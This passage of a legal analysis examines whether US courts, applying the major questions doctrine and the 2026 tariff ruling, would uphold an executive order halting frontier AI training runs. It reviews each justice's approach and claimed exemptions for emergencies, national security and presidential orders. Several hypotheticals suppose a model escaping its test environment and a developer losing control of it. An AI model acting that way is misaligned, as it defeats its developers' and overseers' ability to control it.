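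But OSHA and the CDC could have said the same about COVID-19, and it did not help them. The Supreme Court observed that no regulation under the 1944 statute had come close to the eviction moratorium in size or scope. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out in dissent that health authorities had restricted evictions during the influenza outbreak of 1920, well before Congress wrote the statute, but this did not persuade the majority. If a historical example of the same measure against the same kind of danger was not enough, a government with no example will need a stronger argument than the newness of AI.

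The government's best evidence of past practice is the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. That would help an agency relying on the export statute, but it would be of little use to one relying on the Defense Production Act, because practice under one law is almost no evidence of what Congress meant by another.

### What the executive would become

In *West Virginia*, Roberts was concerned that the Clean Power Plan changed the EPA's job. The agency had been checking whether each plant ran as cleanly as it could. Now it would decide how much of the country's electricity should come from coal, and on the same theory it could have forced coal plants to stop making power altogether. In a footnote, he doubted that a law about standards of performance for existing plants would let the EPA direct them "to effectively cease to exist."

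A halt raises this problem because its purpose is to stop an activity. A statute that lets officials set conditions on how a company works does not obviously let them forbid the work. The tobacco case involved the same step, from supervising the sale of products to a power that could have ended their sale. The developers would argue that Congress usually says explicitly when it wants an industry to stop doing something.

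Courts would also ask why this agency should decide. The EPA had admitted in a funding request that understanding trends in the electricity system required expertise it had not traditionally needed, and Roberts used the admission against it. No federal agency was set up to judge whether an AI system is too capable to build. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has relevant technical knowledge, but Mark and Scher point out that its statute lets it write standards and seek voluntary commitments, without any power to enforce them. Its parent, the Commerce Department, could reply that it has long judged which technologies are too dangerous to export, but that is quite different from judging which ones Americans may develop at home.

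### What Congress has done

Congress's record helps the developers less than it helped the challengers in the earlier cases. Congress had rejected carbon trading bills more than once, whereas the AI bills are still pending. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, but hundreds of bills lapse because Congress runs out of time, and a judge should be slow to treat a lapse as a decision to reject the bill.

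However, the developers do not have to prove that Congress rejected a bill. Gorsuch explained that the Court uses failed bills to decide whether a question is major, not what the older statute means. A pending bill may be nearly as good for showing that a question is major, since it shows that elected lawmakers are debating the matter and consider it theirs to decide. The Court has also sometimes expected Congress to act quickly. In the eviction case, it noted that Congress had failed to act in the several weeks before the moratorium expired, despite being on notice that an extension would almost surely need new legislation.

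In December 2020 Congress extended the CDC's moratorium by a month and named the section on which the agency relied. No agency could claim similar support for an AI halt. Breyer took the extension as a sign that lawmakers accepted the CDC's reading, but the majority did not.

### Mark and Scher's argument

Mark and Scher write that there is "no doubt" that approval regulation for AI would raise a major question. They use the term to mean a licensing system, like those for new drugs and aircraft, in which a developer needs the government's permission to train a model, release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or let customers use it. They call the regulation of AI a profound question of political and economic significance, citing the investment figure for 2024.

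Mark and Scher then look for an agency that already has the necessary power. The Federal Aviation Administration can regulate AI in aircraft, and the FDA can regulate it in medical devices, but each can do so only within its own field. Mark and Scher find no agency with authority over what AI models in general can do. They conclude that Congress must pass a new law, which need not list every policy but must make clear that the agency may restrict development.

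This is convincing for the system they describe. A permanent licensing scheme for a whole industry would have all four signs. Like the eviction moratorium, it would also give one official a choice that affects almost everybody in a field, with no obvious stopping point.

Their certainty is harder to justify for some halts. They infer from the size of the AI industry that any attempt to regulate it is important, which settles the matter only if significance is enough to make a question major and if the judge measures the industry rather than the order. By that reasoning, a fire inspector who closed one of Anthropic's buildings would be deciding a major question. Their claim that no agency has the power also dates from September 2025, nine months before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic.

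### The case for treating a short halt as ordinary

A government lawyer could concede everything Mark and Scher say about licensing and still defend a 90-day order against three companies. The order would require them to postpone specific projects, leave the rest of the industry alone and expire on its own. If the delay cost each company $2 billion, the total would be $6 billion, which is about an eighth of the rental aid in the eviction case and less than a seventieth of the debt in *Nebraska*.

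The developers would answer that $6 billion is still "billions of dollars", the phrase Gorsuch used for his economic trigger. They would add that three months is a long time in AI, and a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers for good. Both points have some force. But agencies fairly often impose costs of a few billion dollars, and if every such rule raised a major question, the Court could hardly keep calling these cases "extraordinary".

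A second argument is that Congress passes emergency statutes because it cannot predict the next crisis, so it is odd to fault an official who uses one for lacking a specific provision. Stopping a dangerous activity until someone can find out what went wrong is also one of the most familiar emergency measures. The majority in the eviction case did not object to quarantining infected people, although a quarantine restricts a person's freedom far more than a ban on evictions restricts a landlord's.

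The comparison with quarantine helps separate good halts from bad ones. Stopping the training run in which a model escaped from its test environment deals directly with the source of the danger, as a quarantine does. A halt on every run in the country, because one might someday produce something dangerous, relies on more guesses. It is closer to the eviction moratorium, which the Court rejected partly because evictions were only indirectly connected to the spread of disease.

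The emergency argument has failed before, though. In *Nebraska*, the government told the Supreme Court that Congress had meant to give the secretary wide discretion for unforeseen emergencies, and that the pandemic's scale justified an unprecedented plan. The majority replied that the issue was who had the authority to act, not whether someone should. The Court cited *Youngstown* for the same point in the eviction case. The pre-2026 cases also offer little support for the separate argument that emergencies or national security should be exempt from the doctrine altogether.

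An end date also doesn't guarantee that a halt would escape the major questions doctrine. The CDC's last eviction moratorium was due to run for only two months from 3 August 2021. Breyer, dissenting, stressed that it applied only where transmission was high and would end in a county once cases fell. The majority considered it almost indistinguishable from the previous moratorium, which the CDC had itself extended three times. On 26 August, after the new moratorium had run for 23 days, the majority let the judgment against it take effect. An agency that kept renewing a 90-day halt would invite the same suspicion.

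### The power behind each order

The broad order would raise a major question on any of the justices' approaches. It could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and would settle a matter that Congress is debating, so Gorsuch's first two triggers are present. It would also use laws about supplies, foreign transactions and exports to forbid domestic research. Kagan, who cares more about whether the power suits the agency and the statute, would find those laws a poor fit for a ban on training. In the 2026 tariff case, Roberts thought the stakes dwarfed those of the earlier major questions cases. A government lawyer might point out that even a broad AI halt would affect fewer transactions than a tariff on most imports. But the Court also found a major question in a moratorium on evictions, so the order's stakes only have to be as large as that moratorium's.

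Whether the narrow order raises a major question is uncertain, and the answer may depend less on the order's cost than on the agency's legal theory. In these cases, courts considered the power that the executive's reading would create, not just the action before them. The EPA had chosen a moderate reduction in coal, and the Court asked whether it could have demanded the end of coal. If an agency had stopped three runs for 90 days, a judge would similarly ask what prevented it from stopping all runs indefinitely.

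If the agency's only answer is that officials must find a halt "necessary or appropriate", the phrase in the Defense Production Act, its case is weak. The CDC relied on a similar phrase, and the Court counted it against the CDC that it could identify no limit except its own view of what was necessary. The agency would do better with a reading that allows the narrow order and rules out the broad one, for example that the statute reaches only a particular facility or system that officials have linked to a documented danger. The runs at the two companies that had no incident would then be the hardest part of the order to defend, and the agency might be wise to leave them out.

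## What counts as clear authorization after the tariff ruling

A halt that raises a major question needs clear authorization from Congress, but the Supreme Court justices disagree about what makes authorization clear. They debated this in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which struck down the tariffs President Trump imposed under IEEPA. The nine justices issued seven opinions, and no account of the major questions doctrine won five votes.

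### The tariffs and the lawsuits

Once the president has declared an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, IEEPA lets him "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In February 2025, Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and put tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China. In April he declared another emergency over the trade deficit and imposed a tariff of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries. He then changed the rates often, and within about a week of the April announcement the total rate on most Chinese goods had reached 145%. The government collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs, according to law professor Ronald Levin's essay *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* in The Regulatory Review.

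Two small businesses sued in the federal district court in Washington, and five others sued in the Court of International Trade together with 12 states. Both groups won. However, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains, the lower courts paused their rulings, so importers kept paying the tariffs until the Supreme Court decided the cases on 20 February 2026. The Court held that only the trade court could hear such cases, so it ordered the dismissal of the Washington suit, which gave the decision its name, and ruled for the challengers in the other suit.

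### Six votes for the result, three for the doctrine

Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion. Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined all of it, while Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson joined only parts. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

The parts of the opinion with six votes hold that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and the government conceded that the president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so any authority had to come from the statute. The majority found that "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate securities trading but not tax it. The government could not name a statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax, and none of IEEPA's other verbs concerns raising money.

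Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part that applies the major questions doctrine. Roberts observed there that Congress delegates tariff power in explicit terms and with strict limits. One statute limits tariffs to 15% and 150 days, and others require investigations and public hearings. On the government's reading of IEEPA, a president could avoid all these limits by declaring an emergency. Roberts also cited the lack of precedent and stressed the stakes, noting that the government itself had boasted of projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. He concluded that the president needed clear authorization and did not have it, and he rejected the exceptions the government proposed for emergencies and foreign affairs.

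Only the parts of the tariff ruling that received six votes are binding precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Kavanaugh likewise doubted that Roberts's major questions analysis would control later cases. The major questions doctrine still binds lower courts, because majorities adopted it in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, and the tariff ruling overruled neither case.

A government lawyer defending a halt would stress that the six-vote holding is narrow. A ban on training raises no revenue, so it matters little that "regulate" does not mean "tax". Even in the three-vote part, Roberts wrote that the doctrine applies "with particular force" to Congress's power of the purse, which a halt does not affect. The developers would rely on the majority's reasoning, especially its suspicion of a power that no earlier president had found in the statute.

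None of the justices mentioned AI. What follows about halts is inference from their opinions.

### Gorsuch's clear-statement rule

Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a rule that protects Congress. In his view, an official who claims an extraordinary power must point to a statute that clearly grants it, even if the ordinary meaning of a broad phrase would cover the action. He compares Congress to a person who appoints an agent, and cites old cases in which courts read an agent's powers strictly. An English court held in 1841 that a mine's manager could not borrow on the owners' credit without express authority, even to meet a sudden emergency. In Alabama, a town with power to license liquor sellers charged $1,000 for a licence and jailed a man who did not pay the fine for selling without one. A court held in 1857 that the fee amounted to a ban, which the town's charter did not expressly authorize.

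Gorsuch also gives a practical reason for the rule. If a court reads a vague law in the president's favor, Congress can normally take the power back only by passing a new law, which the president has every incentive to veto.

The Alabama case supports the developers' argument that a power to set conditions on an activity does not include a power to end it. A judge who followed Gorsuch would first decide whether the power to stop the training is extraordinary. If it is, general words such as "necessary or appropriate" would not be enough, and the judge would look for words that describe this kind of power.

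Those words would probably not have to mention AI. Gorsuch denied that he was demanding magic words, and wrote that "monetary exactions on foreign imports" would have authorized tariffs just as well as the word "tariff". That phrase describes the power without listing the goods it covers. If Congress had passed a law in 1950 allowing the president to close any facility whose operation endangers national defense, then by Gorsuch's logic it should be clear enough to close a data center, even though data centers did not exist at the time. The DPA's actual verb is "allocate", which is much less clear.

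### Barrett's reading in context

Barrett joined Roberts's opinion in full but rejected Gorsuch's theory. She repeated her view from *Nebraska* that the major questions doctrine is part of ordinary interpretation. She added that a statute's context includes the Constitution, which gives lawmaking power to Congress, so a reasonable reader expects Congress "to make the big-time policy calls itself". But if the most natural reading of a statute still gives the president the power, Barrett would accept it. She objects to rules that make judges adopt "an inferior-but-tenable reading", because doing so may obstruct a choice that Congress was free to make.

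Barrett and Gorsuch also disagree about an example she gave in *Nebraska*. A parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun, and the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett thinks it is common sense that the parent did not authorize the trip. Gorsuch replied that rollercoasters plainly are fun, and that the same trip might be fine if the other parent had taken the children. In his view, the trip seems wrong only because people already read a babysitter's powers strictly. He is probably right about the example, but this does little to weaken Barrett's theory, because she counts the fact of delegation as part of the context. She suggested that they may differ only over how much clarity a judge should require.

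Barrett accepts clues of authorization that are less obvious than explicit text. Her examples in *Nebraska* include a history of similar actions and an unusually high budget (Troutner 2026, *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*). For a halt, the equivalents might be earlier orders that closed a plant under the same statute, or money Congress had set aside for shutting down dangerous systems.

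Common sense can also favor a limited order. A babysitter whose only instruction is to keep the children entertained may still take them outside if the house fills with smoke. The narrow order is partly like that, at least where it stops the run involved in the incident, while the broad order is more like the amusement park trip.

The choice between the two theories would matter most if the government had the better reading of a general phrase in the statute but could point to no words explicitly authorizing the halt. Barrett's approach would then allow the halt, while Gorsuch's would not.

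### Kagan's ordinary interpretation

Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the Court did not need the major questions doctrine. She read "regulate" in its usual sense, looked at the rest of the statute, and applied a "modicum of common sense" about how Congress delegates. Congress had never let a president alone impose tariffs of whatever size and duration he chose. If IEEPA did, presidents could ignore the limits in every other tariff law.

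Gorsuch accused Kagan of applying the major questions doctrine under another name. He also asked why she read this broad statute narrowly after reading the laws in the eviction, vaccine, coal and student debt cases broadly. Kagan answered that her method will sometimes favor officials and sometimes not, because Congress delegates in different ways. She also denied that she had come to accept the doctrine. Levin, in The Regulatory Review, finds Gorsuch's accusation odd, since judges regularly read one broad statute more generously than another when the contexts differ.

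Developers challenging a halt could not use one of Kagan's best arguments in the tariff case. Congress has not passed a set of carefully limited laws on stopping AI training, so a president who used an older statute would not be evading such limits. The government could also quote her earlier dissents, in which she argued that courts should give broad delegations their full scope.

Her method would still lead a judge to ask how Congress normally lets a president stop a whole activity. Thomas's dissent contains an early example, a 1794 law that allowed the president to place an embargo on all ships in American ports if he thought public safety required it, but only while Congress was not in session. The law specified both the measure and the ships it covered. A single law from 1794 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1950 or 1977, but developers could cite it to show that Congress knows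 how to authorize a shutdown when it wants one.

Jackson would also consult the congressional committee reports on the bill. In the tariff case, the House and Senate reports on IEEPA described a power to control or freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, and neither suggested that it included taxation. In a case about a halt, she would presumably look at what the committees said the older power was for. Their reports would help the government if they discussed closing dangerous plants and not just shortages of materials.

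### Kavanaugh's four factors

Kavanaugh calls himself "a strong proponent" of the major questions doctrine. He agreed that the tariffs were of major economic and political significance but thought IEEPA clearly authorized them. Alternatively, he would have held that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs.

To decide whether a general phrase was clear enough, he considered four factors: whether officials were claiming a new power under an old statute, how they had read the statute in the past, whether the action suited their expertise, and whether the language was obscure. He thought all four favored Trump. President Richard Nixon had put a 10% tariff on most imports in 1971, and his lawyers successfully defended it under an earlier law with the same words. In 1976, the Court unanimously let President Gerald Ford charge fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust" imports. Gorsuch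 applied the same four factors and found that three went against the president. He conceded only that if tariffs suit any official's expertise, they suit the president's.

Although Kavanaugh would have upheld the tariffs, his dissent would give the government limited help in defending a halt. He relied heavily on Nixon's and Ford's actions on imports, and no earlier president took comparable action on computing. On his first two factors, the government could offer little except the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic under the export statute.

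He made two other arguments that would be more helpful. One concerns *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), in which the Court upheld a COVID-19 vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers. The statute did not mention vaccines, but it gave the health department a general power to set safety requirements for healthcare facilities. The Court stressed that the government already required healthcare workers to take safety precautions. An agency that had long imposed safety conditions on AI developers could argue that a short halt was one more precaution, but under the present voluntary framework, no agency has a comparable record.

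Kavanaugh also argued that if IEEPA lets a president ban imports, it must let him impose the milder measure of a tariff. The majority replied that a tariff is a different kind of measure from a ban because it is a tax. Developers challenging the narrow order could not make the same argument, because suspending a training run for 90 days is a milder form of forbidding it. A statute that clearly let the agency forbid the run should therefore let it order a pause.

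### Thomas on what Congress may delegate

Thomas joined Kavanaugh's dissent and wrote separately about which powers Congress may delegate. He believes that Congress cannot delegate "core legislative power", the power to make rules that decide when people lose life, liberty or property, but that it may delegate its other powers, including its power over foreign trade. He considers importing a privilege, so he saw no constitutional objection to letting the president tax it.

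Gorsuch objected that the Constitution lists the powers of Congress without dividing them in this way. He added that even if Congress may give a power away, a court must still ask whether it did.

A ban on domestic training is a rule about what people may do with their own computers, presumably enforced with fines or prison. That looks like core legislative power, which Thomas thinks Congress cannot delegate at all, so even clear authorization would not make the broad order valid. The narrow order might survive if the statute itself contained the rule, for example that nobody may operate a system that has escaped its developer's control, and the agency only had to determine whether a system had escaped. A ban on exporting models would be much easier to defend because it concerns foreign trade.

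Developers could not rely on this argument alone. No other justice joined Thomas's opinion. The Court's current test, which Gorsuch describes as relatively lax, requires only that Congress give the executive an "intelligible principle" to follow.

### What each justice might ask

For each justice, the table gives a question that the justice would probably ask about a halt, inferred from that justice's approach. The questions do not show how anyone would vote.

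| Justice | Approach | Likely question about a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Requires clear authorization, judged by context, common sense and the structure of the Constitution | When Congress has granted powers like this, has it used explicit words and set limits? |
| Gorsuch | Clear-statement rule that protects Congress | Which words specifically let an official stop this kind of activity? |
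| Barrett | Ordinary reading of the text in context | Would a reasonable reader think Congress had left this decision to the executive? |
| Kagan and Sotomayor | Ordinary interpretation without the doctrine | Does a halt fit the words, the rest of the statute and the way Congress usually delegates? |
| Jackson | Kagan's approach, with more weight on committee reports | What did the committees say the power was for? |
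| Kavanaugh and Alito | Clear authorization, judged by four factors | Have officials used the statute this way before, and does the order suit their expertise? |
| Thomas | Kavanaugh's approach, with a separate limit on delegation | Is this a rule about private property that only Congress can make? |

### Did the ruling weaken the doctrine?

Levin thinks the major questions doctrine looks weaker after the tariff case. Kagan reached the same result without it, and Levin finds nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that Roberts would have decided any point differently if the doctrine did not exist. Levin calls Barrett's support for the doctrine "nominal at best" because she now equates it with ordinary interpretation. He does not expect the Court to abandon the doctrine openly soon.

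Max Sarinsky, the legal director of a policy institute at New York University, believes the ruling limited the major questions doctrine. In *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, published in Notice & Comment, he counts at least five justices, and probably six, who would not apply the doctrine based on economic and political significance alone. They would also require the claimed power to be new and to transform the official's role. He also counts at least five justices, and perhaps eight, who use the doctrine to find a statute's best meaning rather than as a rule weighted against the executive. Sarinsky had co-written a brief asking the Court to clarify the doctrine, so he had reason to look for agreement among the opinions.

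His first count would help the government defend the narrow order, which is small and temporary. But that count includes Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who did not adopt his three conditions and see no need for the doctrine. It is safer to say that none of the six justices in the majority relied on size alone.

The figure of eight is hard to accept. Kavanaugh called the doctrine distinct from routine interpretation and a "thumb on the scale" against the executive. He and the two justices who joined him therefore seem closer to Gorsuch than to Barrett, at least in domestic cases. On that count, four justices think the doctrine makes the government's task harder than ordinary interpretation would, and four reject any added burden. Roberts did not commit himself. Sarinsky infers that Roberts leans toward Barrett, since he quoted her *Nebraska* opinion three times and never quoted Gorsuch's opinions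 on the doctrine, but Roberts also insisted on clear authorization.

Troutner, a law student at Berkeley, argues that the ruling gives every judge something to rely on, and early lower-court decisions support this. Judge Wardlaw of the Ninth Circuit seemed to read it as requiring a clear statement, in a separate opinion when that court declined to rehear a case. Judge Bove of the Third Circuit cited Kavanaugh's dissent in similar circumstances, though for a point about what Congress's silence means. Such separate opinions do not bind other judges. At least one trial court, however, has still used the major questions doctrine to decide a case against the president. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* reports that a federal court in Pennsylvania relied on it to reject the administration's claim that it may detain all undocumented immigrants without a bond hearing.

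Developers challenging a halt would be wise to argue first that the statute does not authorize it on an ordinary reading, because that argument won six votes in the tariff case. They could then add that the government lacks clear authorization. If they won, the president might try another statute. After the tariff ruling, Trump reimposed some of the tariffs under other laws, and by July 2026 challengers were contesting those in court too.

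## Whether emergencies, national security or the president are exempt

If the government cannot show clear authorization for a halt, it might argue that it does not need it because the major questions doctrine does not apply to emergencies, to national security and foreign affairs, or to decisions the president makes himself. An exemption would only remove the extra burden that some justices place on the executive. The court would still look for the best reading of the statute.

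### Emergencies

In the tariff case, the government argued for an emergency exemption much as it had in *Nebraska*. Roberts again rejected the argument, writing in the Supreme Court's lead opinion that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine". He quoted Jackson's remark in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of emergencies under IEEPA are still in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis, more than 40 years ago. Roberts therefore expected Congress to word emergency statutes with particular care.

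Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part, so a government lawyer could argue that the question is still open. But the *Nebraska* opinion on which Roberts relied had six votes, including those of all three justices who dissented in the tariff case. The lawyer might reply that *Nebraska* interpreted one statute about student aid and did not decide how to read emergency statutes in general. That is a fair point, but no justice has argued for a general emergency exemption. Kavanaugh based his proposed exemption on foreign affairs, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson do not use the doctrine, so they have no need for an exemption.

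An emergency can still help the government as part of a statute's context. Judge Richard Taranto, dissenting in the tariff case at the Federal Circuit, thought that applying an emergency law's broad words as written was hardly "unheralded". If a model had just escaped from its test environment, a judge might reason the same way about a statute that lets officials stop dangerous activities. A technology that may be years away is harder to see as an emergency.

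### Kavanaugh's exemption for national security and foreign affairs

The second exemption has much more support on the Court. Kavanaugh proposed it in a concurrence, which no other justice joined, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about charges that telecommunications companies pay to subsidize phone service. He wrote that courts presume Congress has not let the president decide major questions "in the domestic sphere" unless it clearly says so. In national security and foreign policy, he thought, Congress usually intends to give the president flexibility, and it spells out limits when it wants them. He treated these fields differently because threats and diplomatic problems keep changing and because the president has some constitutional power of his own there.

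Thomas and Alito did join his dissent in the tariff case, where he developed the argument:

1. The major questions doctrine rests on the separation of powers and on a practical understanding of what Congress intends.
2. The Court has long allowed Congress to delegate more freely in foreign affairs than at home, so the separation of powers gives judges less reason to read such delegations narrowly.
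3. Congress writes foreign affairs statutes broadly on purpose, so a presumption against broad delegation misreads its intentions.

Kavanaugh added that the Court had never applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) agreed with him and noted that early Congresses often delegated power over foreign commerce to the president.

Kavanaugh also relied on two precedents that he believes would almost certainly have been decided differently under the major questions doctrine. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court held that this allowed the military to detain an American citizen who had fought with the Taliban, although the law did not mention detention. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let the president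 suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the settlement that freed the hostages, while admitting that no statute specifically authorized the suspension.

Roberts rejected the exemption for tariffs because the president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime. He left other cases open with the phrase "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Gorsuch offered a narrower exemption, under which the doctrine may have less force where Congress's powers overlap with the president's own constitutional powers, such as commanding the armed forces or negotiating treaties. This would explain Kavanaugh's precedents, since detaining enemy fighters is part of waging war and settling claims is part of diplomacy. Gorsuch also worried that Kavanaugh's version has no obvious limit. Climate change and COVID-19 were global problems, yet the Court had applied the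 doctrine to power plants and vaccines.

Kavanaugh replied that nobody can say exactly which powers belong to the president alone, and that Gorsuch's test would be "jurisprudentially chaotic". He has a point about war and diplomacy, where lawyers have argued over the boundary for two centuries. But the boundary is clearer for a ban on private research inside the United States, because the president has no recognized power of his own to order one, except perhaps in a sudden attack.

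Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs. They are the three dissenters plus Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who do not recognize the doctrine at all. His count is right, but it should not reassure a government lawyer much, because Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson read IEEPA without the doctrine and still voted against the president.

### When the danger is an American company's own model

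Kavanaugh could easily classify tariffs as foreign affairs because they apply to goods from abroad and not, as he pointed out, to goods produced in America. An order that stops a Texas developer from training a model on its own computers would be harder to classify that way, because the work is domestic.

The government's best reply is that Kavanaugh's exemption also covers national security, and a threat to the country can begin inside it. Hamdi was an American citizen held in a military prison on American soil. A dangerous model could also attack computers in other countries, or a foreign government could steal it. On this argument, where the developer is located matters less than who might be harmed.

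*Youngstown* is an awkward precedent for that argument. Kavanaugh repeatedly cites a footnote in Jackson's opinion that separates internal affairs from external ones. The case concerned steel for an army fighting in Korea, yet Jackson still treated control of the mills as an internal matter. He warned against letting a president use a foreign military commitment to enlarge his power over the country's internal affairs. A halt based on a statute would be legally stronger than Truman's seizure, which had no statutory basis, but the statute would not make control of a domestic data center a foreign matter.

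An unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (2026), gives developers a more detailed argument. It contrasts two ways presidents have used the same trade and security statutes. In the older cases, they put pressure on foreigners during a particular crisis, as when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government assets to free the hostages. More recently, they have used these laws to reshape the American economy. The note's examples include the steel and aluminum tariffs of 2018, the global tariffs of 2025 and President Joe Biden's decision to block a Japanese company's $14.9 billion purchase of U.S. Steel.

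Courts have traditionally justified leniency in security cases by pointing to the executive's expertise, speed and secrecy. The note argues that these reasons do not fit the newer measures. Biden reportedly followed his domestic political advisers on U.S. Steel and overruled his national security adviser and his secretaries of state and defense. In 2018, Trump accepted the Commerce Department's view that steel and aluminum imports endangered military supplies, although the Defense Department disagreed. Rebuilding an industry also takes years, so the president has time to go to Congress. The note concludes that courts should apply the major questions doctrine to such measures without special leniency.

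The argument is strong against the broad order, which would change the direction of a whole American industry indefinitely. It is weaker against a short halt after an incident, when speed, secrecy and expertise matter. Officials might have to act within hours, on classified evidence about what the model did, and they would not be trying to protect an industry from competition. But the older cases in the note all involved a foreign adversary, whereas this halt would involve an American company that had lost control of its model.

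A court that found the note persuasive would probably want to know who had asked for the halt. The security justification would be much more convincing if the government's own cybersecurity experts had requested the order than if political advisers had pushed it through over the experts' objections.

### An international agreement to halt

The president would have a better claim to the foreign affairs exemption if he negotiated an agreement with China in which both countries promised to stop training superintelligence. Gorsuch mentioned the power to negotiate treaties as one that can overlap with Congress's powers, and a ban on domestic training would be how the United States kept its promise.

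*Dames & Moore* is the closest precedent. The suspension of claims took away a right that Americans had against Iran, and the Court upheld it largely because Congress had long accepted presidential settlements of this kind, with at least ten made since 1952. The Harvard note also reports that the law professors Kristen Eichensehr and Oona Hathaway argue that the major questions doctrine should not restrict statutes that let the president make international agreements. They rely on a long history of broad delegations. In 1934, for example, Congress let the president change tariff rates as "required or appropriate" to carry out trade agreements.

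However, Congress has no comparable history of accepting agreements that forbid private research. A deal also does not show that Congress gave the president the power to carry it out. If it did, a president could gain power over Americans by promising a foreign government that he would use it. The government told the Court that the 2025 tariffs had helped produce trade deals worth trillions of dollars, with partners including China, Japan and the United Kingdom, and it still lost.

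The president's authority would depend heavily on the form of the agreement. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that a president cannot by himself give domestic legal force to a treaty that was not meant to have it automatically. If he signed an agreement without Congress, he would therefore still have to rely on the old statutes, though courts might read them more sympathetically. A treaty that two-thirds of the Senate approved, with terms that applied directly to developers, could supply the missing authority itself, though a president with that much Senate support for a halt would have much less need of the old statutes.

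### Orders that the president signs himself

The third claimed exemption, for actions by the president, comes from litigation over vaccines. In September 2021, Biden ordered federal agencies to require their contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. He relied on a 1949 procurement law that lets the president set policies he considers necessary to make government purchasing economical and efficient. Several states sued, and the appeals courts disagreed about whether the major questions doctrine applies to a president.

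In *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the major questions doctrine does not apply to the president. The judges stressed that the Supreme Court usually asks whether Congress spoke clearly when it gave a decision to "an agency". They thought the doctrine reflects distrust of agencies, which, unlike the president, do not answer directly to voters. They also compared the doctrine to the APA, which does not cover the president because Congress never expressly said it should.

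The Fifth Circuit had taken the opposite view a few months earlier. It reasoned that the Constitution makes one president responsible for the whole executive branch, so courts should treat a power given to him like a power given to an agency. Mayer Brown (2023), a law firm, described the conflict between the two courts. The Sixth and Eleventh Circuits had also ruled against the mandate, but the Ninth Circuit criticized both for not explaining why limits on agencies should bind a president.

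Biden revoked the mandate on 9 May 2023, less than three weeks after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. That December the court vacated its opinion because the dispute was over, according to the order on FindLaw's *Mayes v. Biden* page. A government lawyer can still use the same reasoning but cannot cite the opinion as binding precedent.

The tariff ruling makes the Ninth Circuit's view that the president is exempt hard to defend. IEEPA gives its powers to the president by name, and Trump imposed the tariffs himself, but Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett still required him to show clear authorization. The three dissenters did not claim a general exemption for presidents either, and Kavanaugh had already written in a 2025 concurrence that the presumption against major delegations applies to the president in domestic matters. No justice therefore seems to support the Ninth Circuit's position. Six seem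 willing to apply the doctrine to a president in domestic matters, and the other three do not apply it to anyone.

There is also a good reason to reject it, which is that if the doctrine protects Congress's power to make laws, it should not matter whether an agency or the president takes that power. A president is arguably the greater danger to Congress, because he can also veto its bills. And if his signature were enough to avoid the doctrine, he could sign every controversial agency order himself. Gorsuch accepts one limit, that the doctrine does not apply when a president uses only his own constitutional powers. That limit would cover a president who shut down a runaway model without citing any statute, but he would then have to win under *Youngstown*.

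The contractor cases suggest that a president could discourage training less directly, by making it a condition of federal contracts that a developer not train superintelligence. The Ninth Circuit regarded the vaccine mandate as a decision about what the government buys and from whom, not as regulation. It listed earlier purchasing conditions on racial discrimination, wages and prices, and sick leave. The Fifth Circuit considered the vaccine mandate too broad to be a purchasing decision, and a research ban would have an even weaker connection to efficient purchasing. A developer could also avoid the condition by giving up its federal contracts.

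### Deference to a finding of danger

Courts defer to the government's findings of fact on security but not to its reading of a statute, so this deference is not a fourth exemption, though a government lawyer might present it as one.

*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) shows how far such deference can go. In 2017, Trump restricted entry to the United States by nationals of eight countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. The immigration statute lets the president "suspend the entry" of foreigners if he finds that it would harm the country's interests. The Court upheld the restrictions by five votes to four. Roberts wrote that the statute "exudes deference to the President in every clause", and he refused the challengers' request to examine whether Trump's reasons were persuasive. He doubted that the president had to explain himself in much detail, and noted that Trump's 12-page proclamation was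 more detailed than any earlier order under the same provision. He added that a president who takes a preventive measure does not need complete evidence before courts give weight to his conclusions.

This would help a president who had found that a training run was dangerous. Evidence about future AI systems will always be incomplete, and a judge who followed *Hawaii* would not demand proof that the model would cause a catastrophe. Courts are especially reluctant to second-guess the executive's factual findings about emergencies, according to the Harvard note, which cites other research.

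But the travel restrictions did what the statute expressly allowed, since a power to "suspend the entry" of foreigners is a power to keep them out. In the tariff case, by contrast, the challengers argued both that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs and that Trump's tariffs did not deal with a genuine emergency. The Court decided only the first point, as Kavanaugh noted in his dissent. It therefore ruled against Trump without rejecting his findings about drugs and trade deficits.

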